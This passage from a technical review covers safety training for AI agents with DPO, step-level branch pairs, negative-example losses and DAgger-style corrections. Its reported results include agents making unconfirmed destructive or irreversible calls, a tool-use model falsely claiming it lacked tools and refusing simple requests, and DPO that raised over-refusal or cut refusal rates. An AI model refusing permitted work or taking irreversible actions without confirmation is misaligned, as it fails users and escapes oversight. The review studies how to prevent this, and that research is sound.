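If the unsafe and corrected runs start with the same steps, those steps cancel out in the preference loss. Every action after the first difference affects the loss, whether or not it relates to safety.

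Suppose two runs of the drive task differ in ten choices. One is whether to clear the cache or delete the archive, and the other nine are choices such as which folder to list first and how to word the report. Suppose also that training reaches a margin of $\ln 8$, spread evenly across the choices for simplicity. Each choice then gets about 0.21, and the odds of clearing the cache over deleting the archive rise from 1.5 to 1.85. In a branch pair with the same loss, the whole margin falls on that one choice, and the odds rise from 1.5 to 12.

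Training on whole-run pairs can also teach the agent the wrong lesson. If the agent in the safe run happened to clear the cache without opening the design team's note, reading the note appears only in the rejected run, and DPO makes the agent less likely to read it.

With enough pairs, accidental differences between the safe and unsafe runs should average out, but differences that tend to accompany safety will remain. For example, an agent that does little has few chances to cause harm, so the safe runs may include many that stopped early, and the model can learn to stop early too.

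*Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) points out that ordinary DPO can miss unsafe reasoning that leads to a safe final answer, because it judges the response as a whole. The paper instead compares the reasoning and the answer separately.

Results on ordinary tasks are less one-sided. In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained agents on household, shopping and database tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 60.9 after SFT, 63.5 after DPO on whole runs and 63.8 after step-level DPO. The last two scores are nearly equal, perhaps because the two sides of each step-level pair shared a history but still included every later step, which left much of the dilution in place.

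Another reason, according to Gao and colleagues, is that judging a single step can be noisy. Without a rule for deciding which action was right, a developer has to run the agent onward from that step several times and see how often it succeeds. If an action leads to success half the time, an estimate from five attempts has a standard error of 22 percentage points. They got their best score, 67.3, by adding comparisons of short groups of actions, such as walking to a fridge, opening it and taking out an apple. Groups might also suit safety problems that span several steps, such as the invoice split into ten payments.

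Safety violations are often easier to locate than the causes of an ordinary failure, because a rule can identify a forbidden action directly. Single-step pairs are therefore more practical for safety, if someone can obtain a safe action in the same context.

### How SafeBranch builds its pairs

*SafeBranch* pairs unsafe and corrected runs from simulated household robots controlled by Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model that can process images. The tasks come from IS-Bench, a test with written rules about hazards such as fire, spills and contaminated food. Each pair starts with one of the agent's own unsafe runs.

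1. **Detect the violation.** A program checks each proposed action against the rules before it executes. After the agent completes the task, another check looks for hazards in the final state. Over 608 runs, the first check triggered 268 times and the second 585 times.
2. **Find the step.** If a check has blocked a proposed action, that action is the bad step. For a hazard left at the end, GPT-4o reads the run and picks the step to redo. If the agent only forgot a final action, such as closing a cabinet, the correction goes at the end and nothing needs undoing.
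3. **Restore the environment** to its state just before that step.
4. **Get a safe action.** GPT-4o writes short feedback, and the agent proposes a new action with the feedback in its context. The agent has to write the action itself.
5. **Delete the feedback,** so that both actions follow the same context.
6. **Filter the pairs.** Merging duplicates reduced 753 pairs to 743. A judge model accepted 675 of them, and a review by the paper's authors left 633.
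7. **Train.** The agent first learns to imitate the safe actions in a short round of SFT. A frozen copy then becomes the reference model for DPO, with $\beta = 0.1$.

Of the 633 pairs, 475 came from the 78 training tasks. The researchers excluded the other 158 because they came from the 32 test tasks.

One of the published runs yields two pairs. The robot has to clean a dusty electric fan with a wet paper towel. It turns on the tap, soaks the towel and proposes to wipe the fan, which is still running. A rule requires the fan to be off, so the check blocks the action. After feedback from GPT-4o, the robot switches the fan off instead. It then wipes the fan and declares the task done while the tap is still running, so the final check triggers and the robot goes back to turn off the tap. Switching off the fan is preferred to wiping it in the first pair, and turning off the tap is preferred to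 declaring the task done in the second.

Neither rejected action is bad in itself. Wiping the fan, for example, is correct one step later, once the fan is off. Because the preferred and rejected actions share a context in which the fan is running, training on the pair teaches the robot to switch the fan off before wiping it, rather than to avoid wiping fans.

The judge model in step 6 checks that the context justifies the safe action without the feedback, that the action can execute and keeps the task moving, and that it removes the hazard. The first condition guards against hindsight leakage. The judge agreed with human reviewers 93% of the time on 100 pairs. The filters also caught all 67 cases in which the "safe" action repeated the unsafe one.

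In 390 of the 743 candidate pairs, the action was unsafe because of an earlier action or state, so finding a bad step often requires looking at more than that step. The new branch avoided the hazard in 255 of these 390 pairs, which means about a third of the attempted repairs failed even with feedback.

The experiments also show why step 5 matters. When the researchers left the feedback in the training prompts and then tested the agent without it, safe success fell from 0.281 to 0.138, while plain task success rose from 0.594 to 0.690. In one case, an agent trained this way justified its action by citing "Step Guidance" that its prompt no longer contained.

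### What 475 pairs achieved

*Safe success* is the share of tasks the agent completes without breaking a safety rule. The table gives safe success first and plain task success in brackets.

| Training | 32 test tasks | ObjectShift (147 tasks) | TaskShift (138 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 (0.656) | 0.051 (0.899) | 0.048 (0.803) |
| SFT on safe actions | 0.219 (0.594) | 0.347 (0.714) | 0.434 (0.755) |
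| DPO on whole runs | 0.000 (0.656) | 0.118 (0.613) | 0.075 (0.748) |
| DPO on whole runs that both finish the task | 0.000 (0.594) | 0.097 (0.796) | 0.063 (0.774) |
| SafeBranch | 0.281 (0.594) | 0.355 (0.819) | 0.469 (0.694) |

SafeBranch completed nine of the 32 test tasks safely, and whole-run DPO completed none. If the two methods were equally good, SafeBranch would get all nine successes only about once in a thousand times. The initial round of SFT doesn't explain the gap, because DPO on the branch pairs without SFT still reached a safe completion rate of 0.250 and kept task success at 0.656.

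Besides dilution, whole-run DPO may have done so badly because its pairs came from a narrow set of easy tasks. The untrained agent completed only one of the 32 test tasks safely, so runs that were both safe and successful were rare. The branch method avoids this scarcity by generating the safe half of each pair. In the same computing time, it produced about 5.2 times as many usable pairs as searching through ordinary attempts.

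The advantage over SFT is much less certain. SafeBranch scored 0.281 and SFT scored 0.219, a difference of two tasks out of 32. The researchers used the same 32 tasks to choose which saved version of each model to report, and they trained each model only once. SafeBranch's score came from training step 30 and had fallen to 0.161 by step 50. The next section discusses whether the rejected actions add anything to imitating the safe ones.

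Of the two larger test sets, ObjectShift adds an extra object to each scene, and TaskShift replaces the object mentioned in the instruction with a kind the agent hasn't handled as a target before. SafeBranch beat SFT by 0.008 on ObjectShift and 0.035 on TaskShift. The exact counts are unclear because SafeBranch's published rates correspond to whole numbers of tasks only if the two sets' totals are swapped.

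These sets may also be easier than they sound. ObjectShift has at most two variants of each original task, so its 147 tasks must come from at least 74 originals. The researchers kept only 32 of the tasks with safety rules out of training, so many of the variants probably come from tasks the agent trained on. That could help explain why SafeBranch scored higher on the changed tasks than on the 32 new ones.

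After safety training, the agent finished 19 of the 32 tasks, down from 21. It finished ten of the 19 unsafely, and in nine of those it left a hazard behind. A GPT-4o critic that checked every step during deployment did better than the trained agent on safe success, scoring 0.406, 0.524 and 0.616 on the three test sets. SafeBranch doesn't need these calls during deployment. Building its training pairs took 1,875 GPT-4o calls, about as many as the critic would make in 235 runs.

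### Other ways to isolate the choice

*A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (Huang, Ding et al., 2025) pairs safe plans with unsafe versions written by a language model. Its method, Safe-Align, gives less weight to the opening actions that the two plans share.

When two plans open with the same steps, those steps cancel out in the plain DPO loss, whatever weight they are given. The weight can matter only if the loss keeps them from canceling, for example by dividing by the length of each plan. A branch pair needs no such weight because the shared steps are in the context and only the two actions are outputs. Safe-Align also relies on invented mistakes, which the agent might never make.

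Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAlign*, find their pairs without restoring an environment. Their subject is coding skill, so the results say nothing directly about safety. They collected 3,168 attempts by stronger models at 186 programming tasks and merged identical openings, which turns the attempts at each task into a tree. Each action $v$ then gets a score:

$$s(v) = \frac{\text{successful runs that pass through } v}{\text{all runs that pass through } v}$$

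Where two actions follow the same history and their scores differ by more than 0.5, they form a pair. This produced 983 pairs.

The trained 14-billion-parameter model fixed 17.7% of the bugs in SWE-Bench-Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. It fixed 13.0% after SFT alone and 5.3% when trained on pairs of whole successful and failed runs. The runs averaged about 41 steps, so paired runs could differ in many irrelevant ways. But length can't fully explain such failures, because whole-run DPO also failed on SafeBranch's household tasks, where reference plans average only six steps.

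The scores are unreliable when few runs share a history. Only 21% of the attempts succeeded. If two equally good actions each have that chance of success and are each tried once, one will succeed and the other fail about a third of the time, and that difference is enough to make them a pair. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same weakness in a reinforcement-learning method that compares actions from states that several runs happen to visit.

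Applied to safety, SEAlign's scoring would also need a verifier that notices harm as well as task success.

### When the action can't be undone

SafeBranch needs a rule that a program can check, a safe alternative at the bad step, and an environment that can return to an exact earlier state. Where no such rule exists, as in the drive run, a model critic has to detect the violation, and its mistakes end up in the preference pairs.

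The second requirement can exclude good corrections, because the judge accepts a safe action only if it advances the task. If `cache` were empty, the right correction would be to ask the design team, but a strict judge could discard that pair for making no progress. A dataset filtered this way would contain many safe continuations and few questions or refusals. To teach the agent to ask and refuse as well, a developer has to let the judge accept those responses.

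The third requirement is the hardest to meet outside a simulator. Restoring a snapshot can't recall a sent email or get a payment back from a supplier. But the developer often doesn't need to undo anything, because a check can hold the proposed action before it executes. For example, an outgoing email can wait in a queue while the agent suggests an alternative in the same context. *SafeBranch* proposes this for physical robots, with a human operator or a safety monitor stopping the action, but doesn't test it on real hardware.

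If the action has already executed, the saved context may still be enough to build a pair. The researchers tried this on SafetyALFRED, another set of household tasks, for which they had recorded runs but no simulator. At each hazardous moment, they gave the model a hint naming the type of hazard, kept its new action if it matched the recorded safe one, and deleted the hint. Further filtering left 367 pairs. The trained model chose the right action at 43.8% of hazards, up from 27.4%. The method produced no pairs about food spoilage, and accuracy on those hazards stayed at 7.9%.

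That test scored one action at a time. Without an environment, nobody can check whether the replacement works or what the agent would do next. *SafeBranch* recommends collecting the data in simulation for hazards that are both irreversible and spread over several steps. For an office agent, the simulation could use a copy of the drive and a mail server that delivers nothing, so the developer can let the agent make the mistake and then restore the copy.

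Developers with only finished runs to train on can still change an agent's behavior using whole-run pairs, as Plaut's experiments on ToolEmu runs (covered later) show. These pairs will work better if the two runs are alike in everything except safety, including whether they complete the task. However, matching on completion alone was not enough to make whole-run DPO work in SafeBranch's tests.

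## Does the unsafe half of the pair teach anything extra?

SafeBranch beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same safe actions by only two tasks out of 32, so the rejected actions may have contributed very little. *SafeBranch* argues that they should matter, because SFT raises the probability of the safe action without showing the model what to avoid. In one task, a robot has to put a peach on a dirty plate. After SFT, it wiped the plate first, as it should, but then kept placing the peach and never declared the task done. The paper takes this as a sign that SFT teaches safe actions without teaching where they apply. More examples of correctly ending a task might also have fixed the problem.

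The opposing view is that good examples do most of the work. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimizes the DPO loss when the preferred and rejected outputs are independent of each other:

$$\pi(y \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid h)\left(\frac{\pi^+(y \mid h)}{\pi^-(y \mid h)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the distributions of preferred and rejected outputs in the data. If the rejected outputs come from the reference model and $\beta = 1$, then $\pi^-$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves only $\pi^+$, which is also the target of SFT on the preferred outputs. At the more common $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio $\pi^+/\pi^-$ is raised to the tenth power, so the rejected half still matters in theory. In the experiments, better preferred responses consistently helped, while the quality of the rejected ones made little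 difference.

Some developers already train only on the corrected half of the pair. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes finding failure-prone decisions in unsuccessful runs, generating related cases, and using the corrected actions for supervised fine-tuning.

### A controlled comparison

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested this question directly by building EffectWorld, a simulated office in which each of 18 tools declares its effect. A "pure" tool only calculates, a "read" tool looks something up, a "write" tool makes a change that can be corrected later, and a "destructive" tool does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients may already have read it. Each tool also declares which resources it reads and writes, and whether calling it twice has the same effect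 as calling it once.

These declarations let a program judge a run without a model or human labels. The verifier replays the recorded calls on a fresh copy of the office and checks three rules. The user must confirm a proposal before any destructive call, and the agent must not repeat a write if that would create a duplicate and must read the current state before changing it. A task counts as a success only if the agent follows these rules, reaches the goal, gives the user the required facts and changes nothing unrelated.

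Each training pair consists of one conversation with two alternative next turns, one good and one bad. If the user wants to cancel a meeting, for example, the agent asks for confirmation in the good turn and deletes the meeting in the bad one. Kovalenko and Redchych generated most of the bad turns with rules that introduce a specific mistake, or by finding unnecessary calls in wasteful runs. In another 1,000 pairs, the good turn is a tool call and the bad turn is a stock refusal, which brings the total to 7,580.

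They compared three ways to use the bad turns. *Unlikelihood training* (UL) lowers the probability of each bad token $y^-_t$ by minimizing the average of

$$-\log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid h, y^-_{<t})\big)$$

*Negative preference optimization* (NPO), which *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced to make models forget text, is DPO without the preferred output:

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \rho^\beta\right), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid h)}$$

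The third method was DPO. All three methods started from the same Qwen3-4B model after SFT and also kept training on good examples. A control continued SFT from that model for the same 300 steps, so only the use of the bad turns differed.

The "new office tasks" below add distracting tools and unfamiliar kinds of requests. The shop is a separate domain whose 17 tools never appear in training.

| Model | Familiar office tasks | New office tasks | Shop tasks | Unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 shop tasks | Declines when no tool fits |
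|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.6% | 51.7% | 74.4% | 7 | 88.8% |
| After SFT | 99.2% | 81.5% | 82.6% | 24 | 75.0% |
| Control (more SFT) | 99.4% | 81.3% | 83.7% | 24 | 77.5% |
| UL | 99.0% | 77.8% | 62.9% | 16 | 66.2% |
| NPO | 99.0% | 77.4% | 71.3% | 16 | 58.3% |
| DPO | 99.4% | 78.7% | 67.1% | 5 | 69.2% |

None of the three methods beat the control on new tasks. Some of the damage occurred because good actions resembled penalized ones. The training pairs penalized handling items one at a time when a batch tool was available, and under UL, success at adding several items to a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%. Training on the bad turns also didn't always prevent the mistakes they targeted. When two contacts had the same first name, no version of the model asked which one the user meant, even though some of the pairs penalized guessing.

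Training on the unsafe half may still have a safety benefit that success rates don't measure. The DPO model made only five unconfirmed payments, cancellations or refunds, compared with 24 for the control, and it changed something unrelated in 1.5% of shop tasks, compared with 5.9%. A developer who cares most about irreversible harm might accept a lower success rate in exchange. But these counts may be unstable, because when Kovalenko and Redchych repeated the NPO training with another random seed, the model's unconfirmed calls rose from 16 to 53. They did not repeat the DPO training. UL also made fewer unconfirmed calls than the control, but it changed something unrelated in 20.7% of shop tasks.

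The pairs that reject stock refusals had a different effect from the rest. Using only those pairs, UL completed 87.8% of shop tasks, four points more than the control. But the model called tools almost indiscriminately and declined only 36.2% of requests that no tool could serve.

### What the good examples taught

Good examples can also teach unwanted behavior. Kovalenko and Redchych first mixed their own runs with public tool-use data, in which many answers contained stock refusals such as "I don't have access to a tool that can do that." The trained model completed 99.4% of familiar office tasks, but its score on one part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard fell from 88.0 to 31.4. It answered 374 of 400 simple requests without calling a tool, usually saying that it lacked the tool it had been given. Filtering out the refusals raised the score to 84.8 but also removed examples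 of declining appropriately, which is why the SFT model in the table declines less often than the untrained one.

Kovalenko and Redchych then added 1,500 examples in which the available tools were on the right topic but couldn't do the job. This raised the rate of correct declining to 89.6%, but it also raised unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop from 24 to 64, perhaps because the model had learned to choose between calling a tool and declining, and to skip confirmation.

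The habit of confirming destructive calls carried over only partly to new tools. Before training, the model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks, and SFT eliminated them. In the shop, where the tools were new, SFT raised the number from 7 to 24. The model seems to have learned to confirm particular office tools rather than irreversible actions in general. The tool descriptions didn't mention effects, so the model had little to generalize from. Adding effects to the descriptions and renaming the office tools in a third of the office runs lowered the shop count only to 19, a drop small enough to be noise.

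Three other small models also made more unconfirmed calls in the shop after SFT, but they had completed at most 14% of its tasks before training and so had few chances to do harm then. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters. The simulated user approves every proposal it recognizes, even one to act on the wrong item, so EffectWorld can't test whether a model would obey a refusal.

### Studies in which failures helped

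*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin et al., 2024) made an influential early case for training on failures. Its method, ETO, trains an agent to imitate expert runs. The agent then attempts the training tasks, and DPO trains it to prefer the expert's run to each of its own failures. ETO raised a Llama-2-7B agent's average score on unfamiliar science experiments from 53.0 to 65.0. Adding the agent's own successful runs to the imitation data, a method called *rejection sampling fine-tuning* (RFT), raised it only to 54.3. ETO also improved scores on shopping (63.1 to 67.4) and unfamiliar household tasks (67.2 to 72.4).

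These gains can't be credited to the failures alone, because DPO also trained the agent further on the expert runs, and no control agent kept imitating those runs for the same number of steps. ETO also needed the agent to learn from good examples first. Without that step, it lowered the agent's shopping score from 17.9 to 12.5, whereas RFT raised it to 48.4. Adding ETO after RFT raised it further to 51.2.

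Later work on coding agents, such as SEAlign, also found that training on preference pairs works better than SFT alone. Kovalenko and Redchych themselves cite When2Call, which reports that preference training is better than SFT at teaching a model whether to call a tool, ask or decline.

Failures can be useful without serving as rejected outputs. *SENTINEL* (2026) summarizes the errors an agent keeps making, generates practice tasks that target them, and trains the agent on those tasks with reinforcement learning. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a customer-service test from 66.4 to 74.9, and the method also beat reinforcement learning on general practice tasks.

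Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, found that the effect of the rejected half of a DPO pair changes during training. They trained chat models and measured whether each half of the loss moved the model toward the answers it would eventually give. On prompts unlike the training data, the rejected half at first moved the model away from those answers, but later it did more than the chosen half to move the model toward them. Removing the rejected half early in training still lowered the model's win rate, so it seems to be a useful restraint. EffectWorld's 300 steps may have been too few for the later effect to appear, though nobody has tested this.

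### What could explain the disagreement

ETO and SafeBranch use the agent's own mistakes as rejected examples, while most of EffectWorld's are scripted. EffectWorld's SFT model already gave the scripted mistakes roughly 1,100 times less probability per token than the untrained model did (a gap of about 7 nats), so lowering it further could hardly help. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest using the trained agent's own failures as a next step.

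A lack of room for improvement at most partly explains why the rejected turns didn't help. SFT had nearly solved EffectWorld's familiar tasks, but it left almost a fifth of the new office tasks unsolved, and the rejected turns didn't help with those either.

The scale of the loss can matter as much as the data. In NPO, the strength of the push against a bad output is

$$w = \frac{2\rho^\beta}{1 + \rho^\beta}$$

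which starts at 1 and approaches 0 as the output becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Kovalenko and Redchych made three errors in their first attempt. They used the untrained model as the reference, they averaged log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them, and they penalized the marker that closes a tool call, which good turns need too.

Suppose each token in a ten-token bad turn is 7 nats less likely than under the untrained model, and $\beta = 0.1$. If the loss sums the per-token log-ratios, $\rho^\beta = e^{-7}$ and the push is only 0.002, so training would barely change anything. If it averages them, $\rho^\beta = e^{-0.7}$ and the push is 0.66, so training keeps lowering the turn's probability. With the average, training continued until the bad turns were about 30 nats per token less likely than under the untrained model. The NPO and DPO models left 29–68%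 of their tool calls unclosed, and every variant did worse than its control. The problem didn't show in the training curves, because the loss on the bad turns fell to zero as intended.

Song and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared single actions instead of whole runs. The shopping score fell to 8.3 at their usual settings. A lower learning rate and a higher $\beta$ brought it back up to 62.8, still slightly below SFT. They suspect their estimates of which actions were good were inaccurate. A poor result from one choice of settings is therefore weak evidence that rejected actions are useless.

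### How DPO can backfire on safety pairs

DPO rewards a larger gap between two outputs, and the gap can grow while both become less likely. In the earlier drive example, the safe action gained probability and the margin was $\ln 8$. The margin would be the same if the probability of clearing the cache fell from 0.3 to 0.15 and that of deleting the archive fell from 0.2 to 0.0125. The remaining probability, about 0.84, would then go to other actions, which could include asking the user or deleting `projects`.

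According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), several analyses find that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred output in this way. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to a "squeezing effect", which is strongest when the rejected output is already unlikely. For a single choice, an update of size $\eta$ that pushes down action $i$ changes the model's scores $s$ as follows:

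$$s_i \to s_i - \eta\,(1 - \pi(i)), \qquad s_j \to s_j + \eta\,\pi(j) \quad (j \neq i)$$

Training against an unsafe action raises the probability of the most likely action the most. Suppose the agent asks the user with probability 0.6, clears the cache with probability 0.399 and deletes the archive with probability 0.001. One update with $\eta = 1$ against deletion raises the probability of asking to about 0.65 and lowers that of clearing the cache to about 0.35. Deletion started at only 0.001, so almost all of the increase came from clearing the cache, which is also safe. This is a particular risk with scripted mistakes that the model would rarely make.

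The effect can make a model less safe. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes training chat models on pairs of responses to unsafe requests. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. Training shifted probability away from refusals, and Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Developers should therefore be careful with pairs in which both actions are safe and one is merely better worded.

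DPO can also make a model refuse too much. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained chat models from eight families on safety preferences. DPO made them much harder to exploit, but they refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers. With $\beta = 0.01$, the quality of one model's answers collapsed. The paper's alternative to DPO penalizes both outputs for moving away from the reference model, and it avoided most of these problems.

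A large margin isn't a reliable sign of success either. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split 20,000 pairs by how unevenly the two responses depended on the request, as measured by the model's own predictions. Training on the more uneven pairs produced larger margins but slightly worse safety.

### Keeping the failed run and masking the mistake

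A developer can also use a failed run without training the model against any part of it. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 label the steps of failed bug-fixing runs. They then kept the harmful steps as context and trained only on the rest, including any recovery that followed a mistake. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) also recommends keeping an agent's real errors as context only.

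Slinko and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model on 5,000 successful runs, 5,000 failed ones, or both:

| Training data | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Failed runs | 28.5% |
| Failed runs, harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| Successful and failed runs | 28.5% |
| Successful runs only (RFT) | 30.9% |
| Successful runs, and failed runs with harmful steps masked | 32.2% |
| Both, with harmful steps masked in both | 29.4% |

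Even unmasked failures helped a lot, because a stronger model had produced them and most of their steps were sound. Masking made the failures worth adding to the successful runs. The gain over RFT was only 1.3 percentage points, and two models trained with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. Masking steps in the successful runs as well made the result worse, perhaps because the critic removed useful steps.

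JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a blog post about the same work, considers cutting each run at its first mistake or deleting the bad steps, but prefers masking because the model still trains on what really happened. The weak point is the critic, which found only 28% of the harmful steps in a human-labeled sample. That was good enough for fixing bugs, but in safety data the model learns to copy every unsafe action the critic misses.

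## Why might corrected data fail to change the agent's own behavior?

An agent trained on a good correction of its bad step may still delete the archive when it works alone. One reason is the gap between off-policy situations, which come from the training data, and on-policy situations, which the agent reaches through its own actions. The corrected drive run trains the model in a context that contains the design team's note, but in deployment the agent may never open that note.

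A stronger model that writes the correction may phrase the safe step in a way the agent almost never would. Training then changes how the agent writes more than what it decides.

### How small errors compound

Let $d_\pi$ be the distribution of contexts that a policy $\pi$ reaches when it acts. SFT on an expert's runs reduces errors in the expert's contexts, $d_{\pi^*}$, but the agent's safety depends on its behavior in its own contexts, $d_{\pi_\theta}$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell about this gap. If the policy departs from the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's contexts, then over a run of $T$ steps

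$$J(\pi_\theta) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a run and each step costs between 0 and 1.

A simple case shows where the square comes from. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps while it is on familiar ground, and that after its first mistake it is lost and gets every later step wrong. The chance that it leaves familiar ground within 50 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

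Such an agent gets 10.9 of the 50 steps wrong on average, compared with 0.5 if one mistake had no effect on the next. In a run of 100 steps it gets 37.2 wrong, so doubling the length more than triples the errors.

The same paper gives a lower bound on the extra cost when agents can recover from mistakes, as real agents often do. If $\epsilon$ measures disagreement with the expert in the contexts the agent itself reaches, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. An agent that opens the wrong file can close it, so $u$ is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to the run length $T$. But no expert can restore a permanently deleted archive. If the loss counts as a cost at every remaining step, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and this bound is no better than the first one.

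To reduce $\epsilon$ where it matters, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"):

1. Train a first policy on the expert's runs.
2. Let the current policy act, perhaps with the expert taking some of the turns in early rounds.
3. In every context this reaches, ask the expert what it would do there.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train again.
5. Repeat, and keep the policy that does best on validation data.

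If the agent in the drive example skips the note, the expert answers that it should open the text file, and the next version of the agent trains on that answer. The original DAgger paper tested the method on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives guarantees for a version that uses logarithmic loss, as SFT does. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, adapted the method to agents that fix software bugs. Their 4-billion-parameter agent fixed 27.3% of the problems in a standard test, 3.9 percentage points more than the best alternative they trained. The next section covers experiments that correct an agent's own unsafe runs.

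DAgger needs new rollouts and an expert who can answer in every context. A cheaper approach is to give less weight to data that leads where the model wouldn't go. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the loss on token $t$ by

$$w_t = \gamma^{T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(z_j \mid z_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(z_j \mid z_{<j})}$$

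Here $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that generated the data, $T$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the model is half as likely as $\pi_\beta$ to produce each of the next ten tokens, the weight is about 0.001 before any limits on its size. Qwen3-1.7B solved 38.3% of a set of logic puzzles after this training followed by reinforcement learning, compared with 13.1% after ordinary SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

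This could backfire with safety data. One variant gives the whole example a single weight, so a correction the model would almost never make on its own would have little effect on training, even though it may be the correction the model most needs.

### Corrections in unfamiliar words

The model in training might write, "That's design's folder, so I'll clear `cache`," while a stronger model might write, "Per the custodial notice, purging `render-archive` is contraindicated; remediation via `cache` suffices." Both lead to the same command, but they are very different training targets.

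When a stronger model writes the correction in wording the agent would rarely use, the agent may learn the wording without learning the safe action. Suppose the correction has 40 tokens, and one of them determines which folder the agent clears. If the agent gives that token a probability of 0.3, it contributes 1.2 to the loss. If the agent gives each of the other 39 tokens a probability of 0.1, they contribute about 90, so the choice of folder accounts for only 1% of the loss. With wording closer to the agent's own, at 0.8 per token, the other tokens contribute 8.7 and the choice accounts for 12%. In the first case, the agent can greatly reduce its loss by imitating the stronger model's style, so it may learn to write phrases like "per the custodial notice" and still clear the wrong folder.

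Lee and colleagues separate the cost of being safe from the cost of using someone else's words. They measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If the model gives a safe response with probability $\alpha$, then for any distribution $r$ over safe responses,

$$\text{KL}(r \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\ln\alpha + \text{KL}(r \,\|\, \pi_0^+)$$

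where $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi_0^+$ is the same model restricted to its safe responses. Every source of corrections pays the first term. The second is the extra cost of corrections that differ from the model's own safe responses, and it disappears if the developer samples from the model and keeps what is safe. In the drive run, the model asks or clears the cache with probability 0.8, so the first term is only 0.22.

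A model learns little from responses it would have given anyway, but training it on responses far from its own can do damage. Lee and colleagues compared refusals written by the model itself with SafeChain, a dataset of responses from a larger teacher model. On Qwen3-1.7B, the average of the harmful-response and over-refusal rates was 35.3% before training, 37.6% after training on the teacher's responses and 17.4% after training on the model's own. The average score on reasoning tests fell from 64.9% to 60.9% with the teacher's responses, but only to 64.4% with the model's own.

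### Making a correction sound like the model

*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out a flaw in fixing the mismatch by having the model put the expert's answer into its own words. The model rewrites the answer with the expert's version in view, so the result is natural in that context but may be unnatural when the model sees only the question. A safety correction has the same flaw if its writer had a critique in view, even if the critique is deleted afterward.

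They therefore used reinforcement learning to train a small add-on that rewrites answers. A rewrite gets a reward only if its final answer is correct and its reasoning passes a judge model's check. The reward is larger when the original model, given only the question, assigns the rewrite a higher probability, and when the rewrite differs from other rewrites of the same answer.

Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, get a similar result by repeated sampling. They cut a draft answer at a random point and let the model write a new ending with the expert's solution in view. The new draft $y'$ replaces the old draft $y$ with probability

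$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y')\,\kappa(y)}{p(y)\,\kappa(y')}\right\}$$

where $p$ is the probability of a draft without the expert's solution in view, and $\kappa$ is the probability of proposing it with the solution in view. Drafts that the model would write unaided tend to survive. The procedure builds an answer in blocks, with ten rounds for each.

The table gives three scores in each cell: before training, after SFT on the expert's answers, and after SFT on the more natural ones.

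| Study | Task and model | Score on the task | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B | 18.9 → 21.8 / 21.1 | 45.2 → 37.3 / 43.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 10.6 → 15.4 / 16.5 | 40.5 → 32.8 / 37.6 |
| Karan and colleagues | Chemistry, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 → 61.8 / 66.0 | 59.7 → 52.0 / 58.6 |
| Karan and colleagues | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.5 → 24.3 / 49.5 | 42.2 → 38.9 / 42.0 |
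| Karan and colleagues | Medical questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 → 44.8 / 45.8 | 59.7 → 35.3 / 51.6 |

In the fourth row, training on correct expert solutions made the model worse at the task those solutions were for. Elsewhere, natural wording mostly helped the model keep its other abilities. The wording itself seems to matter, because the Llama model's score on other abilities fell from 43.2 to 39.4 when Wang and colleagues removed the reward for probable text. Which wording is natural also depends on the model. When Karan and colleagues trained Qwen on answers resampled for another model, Olmo, Qwen did worse than with any of the methods they compared. A public dataset of safety corrections may therefore suit one model but not another.

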